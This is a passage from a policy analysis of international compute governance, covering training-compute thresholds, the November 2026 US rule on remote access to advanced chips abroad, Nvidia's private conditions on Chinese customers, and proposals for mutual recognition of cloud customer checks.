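The simplest agreement would set one compute threshold for all countries. California, New York and South Korea already nominally share a threshold of 10^26 operations, and Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to the same level. But if countries count operations differently, the same run could be over the threshold in one country and under it in another.

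New York and California have aligned their rules more closely than most jurisdictions are likely to. An earlier New York State Senate text required both 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million, but lawmakers dropped the cost test and adopted California's wording. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws now require identical risk plans and public reports. They still set different deadlines for reporting safety incidents, and only New York requires an ownership statement. The EU and China are unlikely to agree on every detail, since even two American states that regulate the same companies could not agree on a deadline.

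A common method for counting compute would be more useful than a common threshold. The AI Act lets the Commission set binding calculation methods so that developers' documentation is "comparable and verifiable", according to the legal text reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. California's Department of Technology must consider international standards when it reviews the state's definitions each year. If jurisdictions agreed on how to treat precision, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, the EU could keep its threshold of 10^25 and the others 10^26, and a developer would need to calculate its total only once.

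States could also use one form with several thresholds. A developer would fill it in when its model reached the lowest applicable threshold, and send it to each authority once the model passed that authority's threshold. In the 5 × 10^25 FLOP example, the developer would send it to the European Commission but not yet to California. The form could list the compute used for the main run, synthetic data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately, so a government that disagreed with the common method could recalculate the total. It could also include the type and number of chips, their utilization and the dates of use.

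For a customer check, the provider would need to file a shorter form with the customer's registration number, the chips the customer used and the chip-hours. A regulator could match this form with the developer's even if the totals differed. No current law requires this pair of reports, but California and New York provide a precedent for reusing one report under two laws. They may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on safety incidents instead of the state one, although New York would still require a copy of each report.

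This last design seems the most promising for an international agreement because governments would not first have to agree on how much compute is dangerous. However, it would produce more reports than any single high threshold would, and each country would need a separate legal basis for the obligation on providers, since existing laws on developers don't supply one.

### Why fixed thresholds age

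The EU set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP to capture the most advanced models, which the European Commission then thought only a handful of companies could build. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would offset only about 17 months of growth.

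A higher threshold would also miss more of the capable models that better algorithms let developers train with less compute. Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. A government that wants to monitor the most advanced models should raise it as the frontier moves, but one worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, may have to lower it. The EU's definition compares models with the most advanced ones, which favours raising the threshold. An agreement that called only for "regular updates" would not settle whether to raise or lower it.

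Changes in how developers build models add to the problem. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists efficiency, reinforcement learning and distillation as threats to the EU threshold. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The EU guidelines exclude the compute used to train the larger model, so the small one can gain much of its ability and still have a low total. Reinforcement learning is easier to handle because developers can count its compute. Inference compute, which a model uses to answer questions, is harder to include. A model may solve difficult problems by working for a long time on each answer, and this compute doesn't appear in its training total.

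The most obvious remedy is to revise thresholds periodically, but existing laws provide for this only weakly. Under the AI Act, the Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary", but the Act sets no timetable or formula. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, yet two months later Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to an update. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would still have to pass them. An international agreement would be even slower to revise if every member had to ratify each new threshold. Its members could let a technical committee change the threshold within fixed limits, or have it rise by a set amount each year unless they voted otherwise.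 Automatic increases would be predictable, but they could easily fail to match the pace of progress.

Capability triggers would apply the rules to models that can do dangerous things, however much compute went into them. The AI Act already allows this in part. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The developer must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't get an exemption for good safeguards, because the model would still have the underlying capabilities. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission had put off work on the detailed criteria for designation. Capability triggers are also hard to apply to training runs, because a government can't test a model before it exists and a compute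 provider can't test it at all. Capability tests are probably better for deciding what a developer must do with a finished model than for deciding when a provider should report a training run.

A third group of proposals would regulate the developer as a whole. California and New York do this to some extent by reserving their strictest duties for frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Revenue is easy to check and doesn't depend on how anyone counts synthetic data, but it is a poor guide to risk. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no revenue would have only the lighter duties.

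For compute providers, a better trigger might be the total capacity that one customer and its affiliates rent over a period. Providers already have this figure from their bills, and it would include capacity used for experiments, reinforcement learning and inference. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips abroad also measures capacity, with a threshold of 12 million TPP, the export rules' measure of chip speed. But providers would report many companies that only run finished models for the public, and a regulator would still have to ask the developers which of them were training new models.

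## The US rule on remote access to chips abroad

The United States already requires licences, though not reports, based on how much computing capacity is rented. Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence for advanced AI chips bound for a foreign data centre if the data centre gives Chinese companies a large amount of remote access (use of chips over a network without possessing them). This rule is the closest thing now in force to a worldwide customer check for compute providers, because an operator has to find out who owns its customers to know whether it needs a licence.

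### Controlling the chips instead of the service

The US Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export controls did not apply to supplying computing capacity through the cloud, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to companies with Chinese parents dates from November 2023, as Greenberg Traurig note, but it did not cover rented chips. Those companies could still lawfully rent Nvidia's top hardware in Thai or Malaysian data centres, as Stanciuc reported in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026).

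The new rule narrows the old position. It still controls hardware, but whether a licence is needed now depends on the data centre's customers as well as its owner. Anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them between foreign countries or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will give those customers access above a set capacity. As in the 2024 Commerce proposal, a seller can't protect itself by not asking about the customers.

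These customers are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo. The list has more than 20 countries, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea (Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), but China is the one that matters commercially.

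Suppose the 30,000 H100s Ternwick wants are in the American hyperscaler's data centre in Poland. Ternwick is Portuguese, but the rule applies because its parent, Longmere, is in Shanghai. The rule also covers indirect access, so using the Polish reseller makes no difference. If the chips are still on order, whoever ships them for this purpose needs a licence. If the hyperscaler installed them last year for other customers, it needs a licence before it turns them over to Ternwick. Morrison Foerster points out that such a change of use counts even when the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the rule either, because this control lacks the exemption that US export rules often give to foreign products containing only a little American technology.

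All this depends on the hyperscaler learning about Longmere. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. "Robust" is no more precise than "rigorous", the word used in the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China. That earlier rule is more concrete on one point, since it requires licence applicants to list remote users who are in China or seven other places, or who have a parent company there. The due diligence should also reveal an individual owner in Shanghai, but the licence requirement uses the headquarters test, so it would probably not apply to a company with such an owner.

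The rule also leaves a gap within the United States. It would not apply if Ternwick's chips were in Virginia, because it covers only overseas data centres and nobody would have exported the chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, could close this gap (Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the bill aims to bring some foreign use of chips located in the United States under export controls, which would require more customer checks. The bill would also give the bureau clearer legal authority. The think tank IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, written before the November rule, argued that existing law did not clearly cover rented compute at all.

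### Existing customers and online shops

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The bureau can't easily switch off a machine in Johor, but it can stop the operator from receiving more Nvidia chips, which is a serious threat to a company that must replace its hardware every few years. The bureau will decide applications case by case, so the rule does not ban the business outright. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements "contestable", which suggests that operators may dispute them.

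The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show shoppers and social media users. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, gives TikTok's local operations as an example of a business that could benefit. The exemption makes commercial sense, but it is hard to check because providers normally don't look at what a customer runs. A Chinese retailer could use 2,000 chips to run product recommendations by day and train a language model by night, with no difference in its bill.

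### What 12 million TPP means in chips

The rule applies when access exceeds 12 million aggregate TPP. The formula for a chip's total processing performance (TPP) is

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × number of bits in each number.

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, but each number has half as many bits, so the result is the same. TPP therefore avoids the factor of two that makes training compute hard to estimate from chip-hours. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips, and the limit works out at

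12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

This is a small cluster for frontier AI. At 40% utilization, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second, so they would need a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. Ternwick's 30,000 chips total 474 million TPP, about 40 times the limit.

A limit on capacity and a training-run threshold apply to different customers. Every customer in the table has a Chinese parent. All of them train at 40% utilization except Ternwick, which trains at 34%, as before.

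| Customer | Aggregate TPP | Training compute | Over 12 million TPP? | Over 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s training one model for 14 months | 11 million | 1.03 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 H100s training one model for a month | 16 million | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| 5,000 H100s running a finished model | 79 million | None | Yes | No |
| Ternwick: 30,000 H100s for four months | 474 million | 1.06 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

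The capacity limit applies before any training starts and covers inference, as the bureau intended, because it wants to restrict both training and running advanced models. But the limit doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips, so a customer can stay below it and still train a large model by taking longer. A training-run threshold covers that customer, but not a company that rents 5,000 chips to serve a model it trained elsewhere. The threshold also applies to developers of any nationality, while the US limit would not affect an American or Saudi customer with a million chips.

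A customer might also stay under the limit by spreading its work across data centres. Ten data centres with 700 H100s each could together reach 10^25 FLOP in about six weeks if the connections between them were fast enough. The rule therefore adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. They advise operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The definition should work when one operator runs all ten sites, but if each site had a different operator, each operator would see only 700 chips and might not know about the other nine sites.

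### Licences for five more countries

The rule also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The bureau sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

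Shipments to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the new licence if they are reported. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips must report them. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) mentions monthly reports. The exemption covers only the part of the rule on shipments, so Microsoft can bring chips into Singapore without the new licence but still needs one if the data centre will give a Chinese company more than 12 million TPP.

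The bureau also warned governments that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. Foreign people and companies involved in evasion could be added to the Entity List or temporarily lose access to American exports. The rule therefore presses states to supervise their data centres without giving them a say in what that supervision should involve.

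### The AI Diffusion Rule before it

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. It also controlled the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of some advanced closed models, which their developers have not published. Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025 (Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025)). That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removes it.

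The replacement rule imposes no general licence requirement on most countries and drops the control on model weights. It requires more of data centres, though, because operators must now know their customers equally well wherever they are located, whether in Norway or Malaysia.

### How governments and companies responded

Singapore offered to help without promising to enforce the rule. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other states' export controls but would act against businesses that use the country to get around them, and that it could facilitate American checks on companies there (Tham (2026), in *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use, won't allow circumvention*). American officials had already made such a check in June 2025, when they inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Megaspeed has since faced allegations,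 which it denies, of channelling Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. On 17 November the two governments also agreed to work on "trusted access" to American technology for users in Singapore.

Singapore's home affairs ministry, however, complained that American investigators had done little to help its own inquiries despite repeated requests, Garekar reports. A common standard would have to settle in advance how governments respond to each other's requests, since a country that opens its data centres to foreign inspectors will expect help in return.

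Wong also said that most of the advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Nvidia attributed 22% of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips are in use there, according to 2025 figures. An invoice address is therefore a poor guide to where chips are, and a government that wants to supervise data centres needs to know where the chips are as well as who bought them.

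Kirida Bhaopichitr, Thailand's vice minister for commerce, told CNBC that her country did not want to be a transshipment hub and would examine data centres more closely (Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Indonesia began reviewing the rule and asked industry for comments. A few days before the announcement, Malaysia began checking whether chips had left the country, so those checks are not a response to the rule.

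China's foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and an example of long-arm jurisdiction, which means applying one country's law inside another (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted but also asked for consultation (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)).

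Under the rule, operators in Singapore have to audit their clients' direct and indirect owners. Garekar expects a two-tier market in which local and other non-American operators need licences while Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt. Serene Nah, who heads the Asia-Pacific business of the American data centre company Digital Realty, was more relaxed and noted that the rule was still interim.

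The rule is "interim final", meaning that it took effect before the public could comment. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted it. The 90-day comment period runs until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of adding up data centres as subjects for comment. No amendment was known as of early December 2026. A US-Chinese trade truce is also due to end in January, shortly before the comment period closes, so the two governments could easily end up bargaining over the rule.

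### Using it as the core of a common standard

The argument for building on the rule is that its procedures are practical and already exist. A provider can calculate aggregate TPP from its own records without guessing what a customer trained. Checking the customer's ultimate parent stops a group from hiding behind a subsidiary like Ternwick. Because the rule applies to the chips wherever they go, it also covers the foreign subsidiaries of American providers, which the 2024 Commerce proposal left out. A government that controls the supply of chips can punish a careless operator without help from the operator's own government.

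Several allies could adopt the same test and refuse the same customers. But they would first have to agree that Chinese ownership should determine who is refused, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) found foreign governments already wary of the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the US broad authority over a cross-border service. China could hardly join on these terms. If it copied the rule with its own list of suspect countries, the two systems would apply the same kind of test but refuse different customers.

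The rule also serves a different purpose from a reporting agreement. Under it, the US government alone decides who may have access to chips. It does not require providers to report training runs, and it gives other states no right to see the information that the US government gets from licence applications. Its reach also depends on American technology, so it has little effect on a data centre full of Chinese chips.

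An international agreement would do better to use the US rule's measurements without its list of countries. Providers would record the full ownership chain of any customer whose corporate group had access to more than a set amount of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), and would file a report instead of applying for a licence. The United States could still use those records to apply its own test for Chinese parent companies.

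The limit would have to be higher than 12 million TPP, or the reports would include too many ordinary businesses. A customer needs about 2,400 H100s, or 38 million TPP, to reach 10^25 FLOP in four months at 40% utilization, and ten times as many to reach 10^26. States could choose a limit in that range depending on which training runs they wanted reported. They could also count each customer's cumulative chip-hours, to catch customers who rent only 700 chips but use them for longer.

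## Standards set by large cloud and chip companies

Before the US rule took effect, Nvidia had reportedly begun to limit how much of its customers' computing capacity could go to Chinese companies, though no law set that limit. A supplier as large as Nvidia can set a nearly worldwide rule through its terms of sale, and the largest cloud companies could do the same for customer checks.

### How one company's terms spread

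If the American hyperscaler asked every customer renting more than 1,000 H100s for a full list of its owners, it would probably use one procedure and one contract everywhere, because a different procedure in each country would cost more to run and customers would sign up wherever they had to answer the fewest questions. It would also write the same duty into its contract with the Polish reseller, because otherwise Ternwick could avoid the questions by renting from the reseller. Smaller cloud companies would follow because they depend on suppliers who can easily find other buyers for scarce chips. If a supplier wants to know who will use the chips, the smaller companies have to find out.

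The large cloud company can close an account or drop a reseller, and the chip supplier can stop deliveries, without relying on Polish or Singaporean law.

Few companies have as much power over their customers as the large cloud and chip companies. In 2025 Amazon had roughly 30% of the worldwide market for cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Those shares include ordinary storage and web hosting. Ownership of AI compute is a better guide, and five American companies owned 71% of the world's total, although that figure includes chips they use themselves. Nvidia's chips provided more than half of the world's AI compute that year, and nearly every large cloud outside China rents them out.

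The largest cloud companies make little use of this power in their published terms. As of 2025, Amazon's standard agreement required customers to keep their account details accurate, obey export and sanctions laws, and declare that nobody who owned or controlled them was on a sanctions list. Ternwick could make that declaration without naming Longmere. Google and Microsoft prohibited cryptocurrency mining without permission, which shows that a standard contract can restrict what customers do with rented machines, but the companies had no similar clause on large training runs. The contracts that large customers negotiate may well include more requirements.

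In 2023 Microsoft asked governments for stricter rules than these, proposing obligations to "know one's cloud, one's customers, and one's content", licences for data centres that train advanced models, and advance notice of large training runs. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its summary shows no similar proposal from the other four. Microsoft could have put stricter customer checks into its own contracts, but it would have risked losing customers to Amazon and Google, which a law would also bind.

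### Nvidia's conditions for its customers

Nvidia has gone further than the cloud companies, under pressure from the US government. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had drawn up a list of approved buyers in Asia and tightened its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. More than half of its earlier customers there did not make the list, though they could make changes and reapply (Constantin, *Nvidia builds a white list*, 2026). Chip smuggling into China then fell, but Chinese companies turned to foreign clouds (ServerNews, *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем*, 2026). Tencent, for example, arranged to rent 100,000 advanced chips from Oracle.

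Nvidia's next reported condition targeted those rentals. On 3 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told data-centre and cloud companies worldwide to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. Stan (2026) writes in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* that Nvidia's sales staff and regional teams passed on the condition orally and that it applied only to new contracts. Five people described the condition to the newspaper. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it, and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the report.

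How strictly Nvidia applied the limit is unclear. Three people told The Information that it was not a rigid rule, but that Nvidia had also begun asking who the end users of its chips were (Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026)). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* points out that operators would now have to track the Chinese share of their business, but Nvidia seems to have put nothing in writing about how to calculate it. The first reports described a share of services, while later ones described a refusal to sell to anyone renting more than half of its chips to Chinese firms. A cloud company that also sells storage could pass one test and fail the other. It would also have to guess whether to count Ternwick as a Portuguese or a Chinese customer.

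The US government announced its own rule on 16 November, and Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could now expose them to lawsuits (Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Two people told CNBC that companies selling Nvidia's chips went further, warning neoclouds, the smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies (Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*).

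These conditions differ greatly in effect. The table shows how many H100s a company with a single data centre outside the United States could rent to Chinese-owned customers under each, assuming the 49% limit applies to chips.

| H100s in the data centre | Nvidia's 49% limit | US rule, without a licence | Sellers' condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 490 | About 760 | None |
| 10,000 | 4,900 | About 760 | None |
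| 100,000 | 49,000 | About 760 | None |

A percentage limit lets larger clouds rent out more chips before they reach it. Any provider with more than about 61,000 H100s could have rented Ternwick all 30,000 and stayed within Nvidia's limit, even if Ternwick were its only Chinese-owned customer. A limit meant to prevent large training runs would have to use an absolute number, as the US rule does. The sellers' condition is the simplest to apply, but it also excludes a Chinese retailer that wants ten chips for a customer-service chatbot, a use the US rule would normally allow.

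In late November, Nvidia began requiring neoclouds to submit lists of their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. This is closer to a real customer check than its earlier conditions. Faisal (2026) reports the change in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, citing The Information, and adds that Nvidia has not published the requirements. If the lists name only direct customers, they would show the Polish reseller as the customer for Ternwick's chips.

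### How buyers responded

An operator in Singapore told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers, especially outside the United States, and that strict enforcement of the 51% condition could force it to scale back. After the US rule and the sellers' messages, data centres in Asia began looking for American customers. Sellers offered thousands of B300s, one of Nvidia's most advanced chips, many of them meant for data centres that serve Chinese companies (Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). The rental price of a B300 fell by about 7% in a month, to $7.19 an hour. The president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for this hardware, attributed the surge in sales to the US rule, so the effect of the private conditions alone is hard to judge.

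Neoclouds have strong reasons to comply, since many of them depend on Nvidia's money as well as its chips. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia to a central bank for the industry. Under a programme announced in July, Nvidia promises to rent capacity in new data centres and guarantees their owners a minimum revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported in August that Nvidia had told some participants to lease only to customers it approved, which irritated some of them and raised concerns inside Nvidia about antitrust scrutiny. It also reported that Nvidia had paused some deals, but Nvidia said the programme was still in place (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*).

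Close relationships like these have not made it easy to establish who owns a customer. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) describes one customer that was among Nvidia's "preferred partners" and another that changed its name after the US government blacklisted its Chinese parent. Nvidia may not have known about the Chinese owners, or it may have known and considered the sales lawful. Either way, another company could not safely treat Nvidia's approval as proof of who owns a customer.

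### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In September 2026 The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a more formal system of private standards. They wanted to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would be modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Nobody has set out what it could do to a company that broke its standards.

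The reported plan does not cover compute, and Google is the only hyperscaler among the three founders. The authority could still help regulators check developers' own compute totals if OpenAI and Anthropic, as members, agreed to let their cloud companies confirm how many chip-hours they used. This would be fairly easy to add, but it would cover only developers who chose to join, and Longmere would have little reason to join.

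The comparison with FINRA is also generous, because FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the industry, and it answers to a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI companies wanted federal oversight too, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order did not get enough support within the Trump administration.

### Speed, reach and accountability

Private rules take effect quickly. The sellers had their condition in place within ten days of the US rule's announcement, well before that rule's deadline for data centres with existing Chinese customers. Private rules also apply in countries that would never sign an agreement. A data centre in Singapore that needs Nvidia's chips has to accept the seller's terms, whatever its government thinks of US export controls.

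The same features make these rules hard to challenge. A neocloud that loses its chip allocation because Nvidia wrongly believes it serves Chinese companies has no guaranteed way to correct the mistake, unlike customers under the 2024 Commerce proposal. If the condition was oral, the neocloud may also struggle to prove what the rule was. Nvidia also learns who its customers' customers are, which is commercially valuable because it invests in some neoclouds and not others. A government or international body would not see the customer lists unless Nvidia chose to share them.

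Companies also have a financial interest in light checks. At even $2 per chip-hour, Ternwick's contract would be worth about $175 million, and a hyperscaler that asked too many questions could lose all of it to a competitor. Nvidia's sellers set a condition stricter than the law, but they did so during a shortage. Nvidia's Colette Kress said in November that demand for its chips far exceeded supply, and a seller loses little by turning away a buyer when another is waiting. If chips became plentiful, or the US government stopped pressing, the same companies would have much less reason to be strict, so their standards are a weak basis for an agreement that should last for decades.

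Contracts also have little effect where there is no foreign supplier or no cloud customer. China has banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, and a Chinese cloud provider that uses domestic chips has no reason to adopt American terms. A developer that trains on its own hardware has no cloud contract. Nvidia could attach conditions when it sells chips to such a developer, but after delivery its main leverage is over future orders. Google designs its own AI chips, so Nvidia has little leverage over Google's largest training runs.

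### The shutdown of June 2026

Users of a standard run by American companies are also exposed to US government orders. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

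*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reconstructs the day of hurried contacts between companies and officials that preceded the order. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary. It is not known whether anyone outside Amazon checked the finding first. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

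The legal basis was doubtful. The government relied on export control law, but the software never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model on an American server. Renting out computing capacity raises much the same legal question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority. A court might eventually have agreed, but foreign users lost access on the first day.

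The June order concerned models, and no government has yet cut off rented chips worldwide in this way. If one tried, a hyperscaler whose customer checks showed who owned every customer could cut off only the foreign ones and keep serving Americans. Good checks would therefore make such an order less harmful to the United States, and perhaps more tempting. They would not make a Portuguese hospital that rents its chips from an American cloud any safer. Allied governments have good reason to want a say in the standard, and in what the US government may do with the records, before they rely on checks that American companies carry out.

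## Accepting another country's customer checks

Mutual recognition would give allied governments a say in customer checks. Poland, for example, would write and enforce the rules for Polish providers. American companies would accept the results of Polish checks, and Polish companies would accept the results of American ones. No such agreement exists for customers who rent compute, and the closest proposals cover only parts of the idea.

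### How recognition would work

If Poland and the United States both had laws on customer checks, officials would begin by comparing the two laws to find requirements that serve the same purpose. BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, proposed this method for the security certificates of cloud services, with the G7 countries mapping the controls that match and then recognising one another's certificates. For customer checks, officials would soon find differences. If Polish law covered only individuals who own at least 25%, Ternwick's Polish file might not mention Longmere, and the United States could hardly accept it.

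After settling such differences, each government would formally declare the other's rules equivalent. It could limit the declaration, for instance by accepting the other's identity checks but not its checks on who owns the customer.

The Polish reseller would then check Ternwick and give the American hyperscaler a record with the company's registration number, its full ownership chain, the evidence for each link and the date. The hyperscaler would not have to collect the documents again, but it would still monitor how many chips Ternwick used and compare the names with American lists, because Poland's lists are different.

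The two authorities would also have to exchange alerts, because a correct file can go out of date in a day. If Longmere sold Ternwick, or Polish officials found a forged document in the file, the American authority would need to know within a fixed time and pass the alert to its providers.

Each government would keep the right to suspend the arrangement, so the agreement should settle in advance what happens to customers already using chips. Honest companies would lose months of work if recognition ended overnight, but letting every current customer finish would also let Ternwick finish. A sensible compromise would be to stop accepting new customers at once and give existing ones 30 days to pass a direct check.

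### Trusting a state, a provider or a customer

If the United States recognised Poland's rules, it would accept a check by any provider under Polish supervision, including a newly opened one. If it approved only the reseller, it would rely on that company's procedures, and every other Polish provider would have to apply separately. Ternwick could also hold its own credential, such as a digitally signed certificate, to show to any provider in either country.

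Recognising a state's rules takes the least paperwork, but it depends on how well the state supervises its worst provider. Approval of a single provider is easier to withdraw and is close to what the United States does now. A credential would be the most convenient option for customers, but probably also the most dangerous to issue by mistake, because Ternwick could show it to 20 providers in a week and place a small order with each. Providers would need a shared register to see whether the credential was still valid and how much compute its holder had already rented.

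### What has been proposed

Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, come closest to proposing a scheme for compute. AI developers would report to their own governments, which would share selected information with each other under agreed criteria. American cloud companies would confirm that a developer had filed its report, but would not routinely send details of foreign training runs to the US government. A small group of like-minded countries would start the scheme, and others would join later.

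The plan responds to a group of French AI experts who had warned President Macron that American plans for customer checks and training reports threatened privacy and trade secrets, and could "reinforce American dominance". Under Allison and Triolo's scheme, the French developer Mistral AI would report to Paris. But they leave open how to handle large training runs by companies from countries outside the agreement, which is Longmere's situation.

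At the United Nations, mutual recognition has come up only for rules that do not deal with compute customers. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) suggest "templates for mutual recognition" alongside minimum standards for documentation and disclosure about AI.

### Four precedents

The FATF's Recommendation 17 allows countries to let a bank rely on another institution's check of a customer's identity, owners and purpose. The bank must obtain that information immediately, be able to get copies of the documents without delay, and satisfy itself that the other institution is supervised. It must still monitor the account itself, and it remains responsible if the check was wrong. Because the bank would pay any fine, it has good reason to repeat the check, which limits how much work the rule saves. European countries also listed foreign states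 with equivalent rules, but the EU replaced these lists in 2015 with a list of high-risk countries.

Many customs authorities grant trusted-trader status to companies with secure supply chains and inspect them less often. The United States and the EU agreed to recognise each other's trusted traders in 2012, and the EU and China have done so since 2015. These agreements have lasted, even between governments that distrust each other, partly because mistakes are easy to contain when customs officers can still open any container from a trusted company. A compute provider, by contrast, normally cannot look inside a training run.

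The European Commission can declare that another country protects personal data adequately, which lets companies send data there without further safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the first such arrangement with the United States in 2015 and its replacement in 2020, mainly because of American surveillance and the lack of remedies for Europeans. After the 2020 judgment, more than 5,000 companies immediately lost their legal basis for transfers. The EU's General Court upheld a third arrangement in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed. An agreement on compute customers would involve some of the same data, and a European court could also strike it down with immediate effect.

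ITIF's *Technical and Legal Criteria for Assessing Cloud Trustworthiness* (2024) points to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, in which more than 30 countries accept security evaluations of IT products done by accredited laboratories abroad. The arrangement has worked for decades, but in 2014 its members limited automatic recognition of the more demanding evaluations to those that followed a jointly written specification. They trusted one another more readily with basic tests than with thorough ones, and states would probably be similarly reluctant to accept another country's checks on a customer who wants 30,000 chips.

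### One-way recognition by the United States

The closest thing to recognition in the compute market is the validated end-user programme, a one-way US arrangement. The US government approves a foreign company in advance, and exporters can then ship to it without a separate licence for each order. The government extended the programme to data centres in October 2024.

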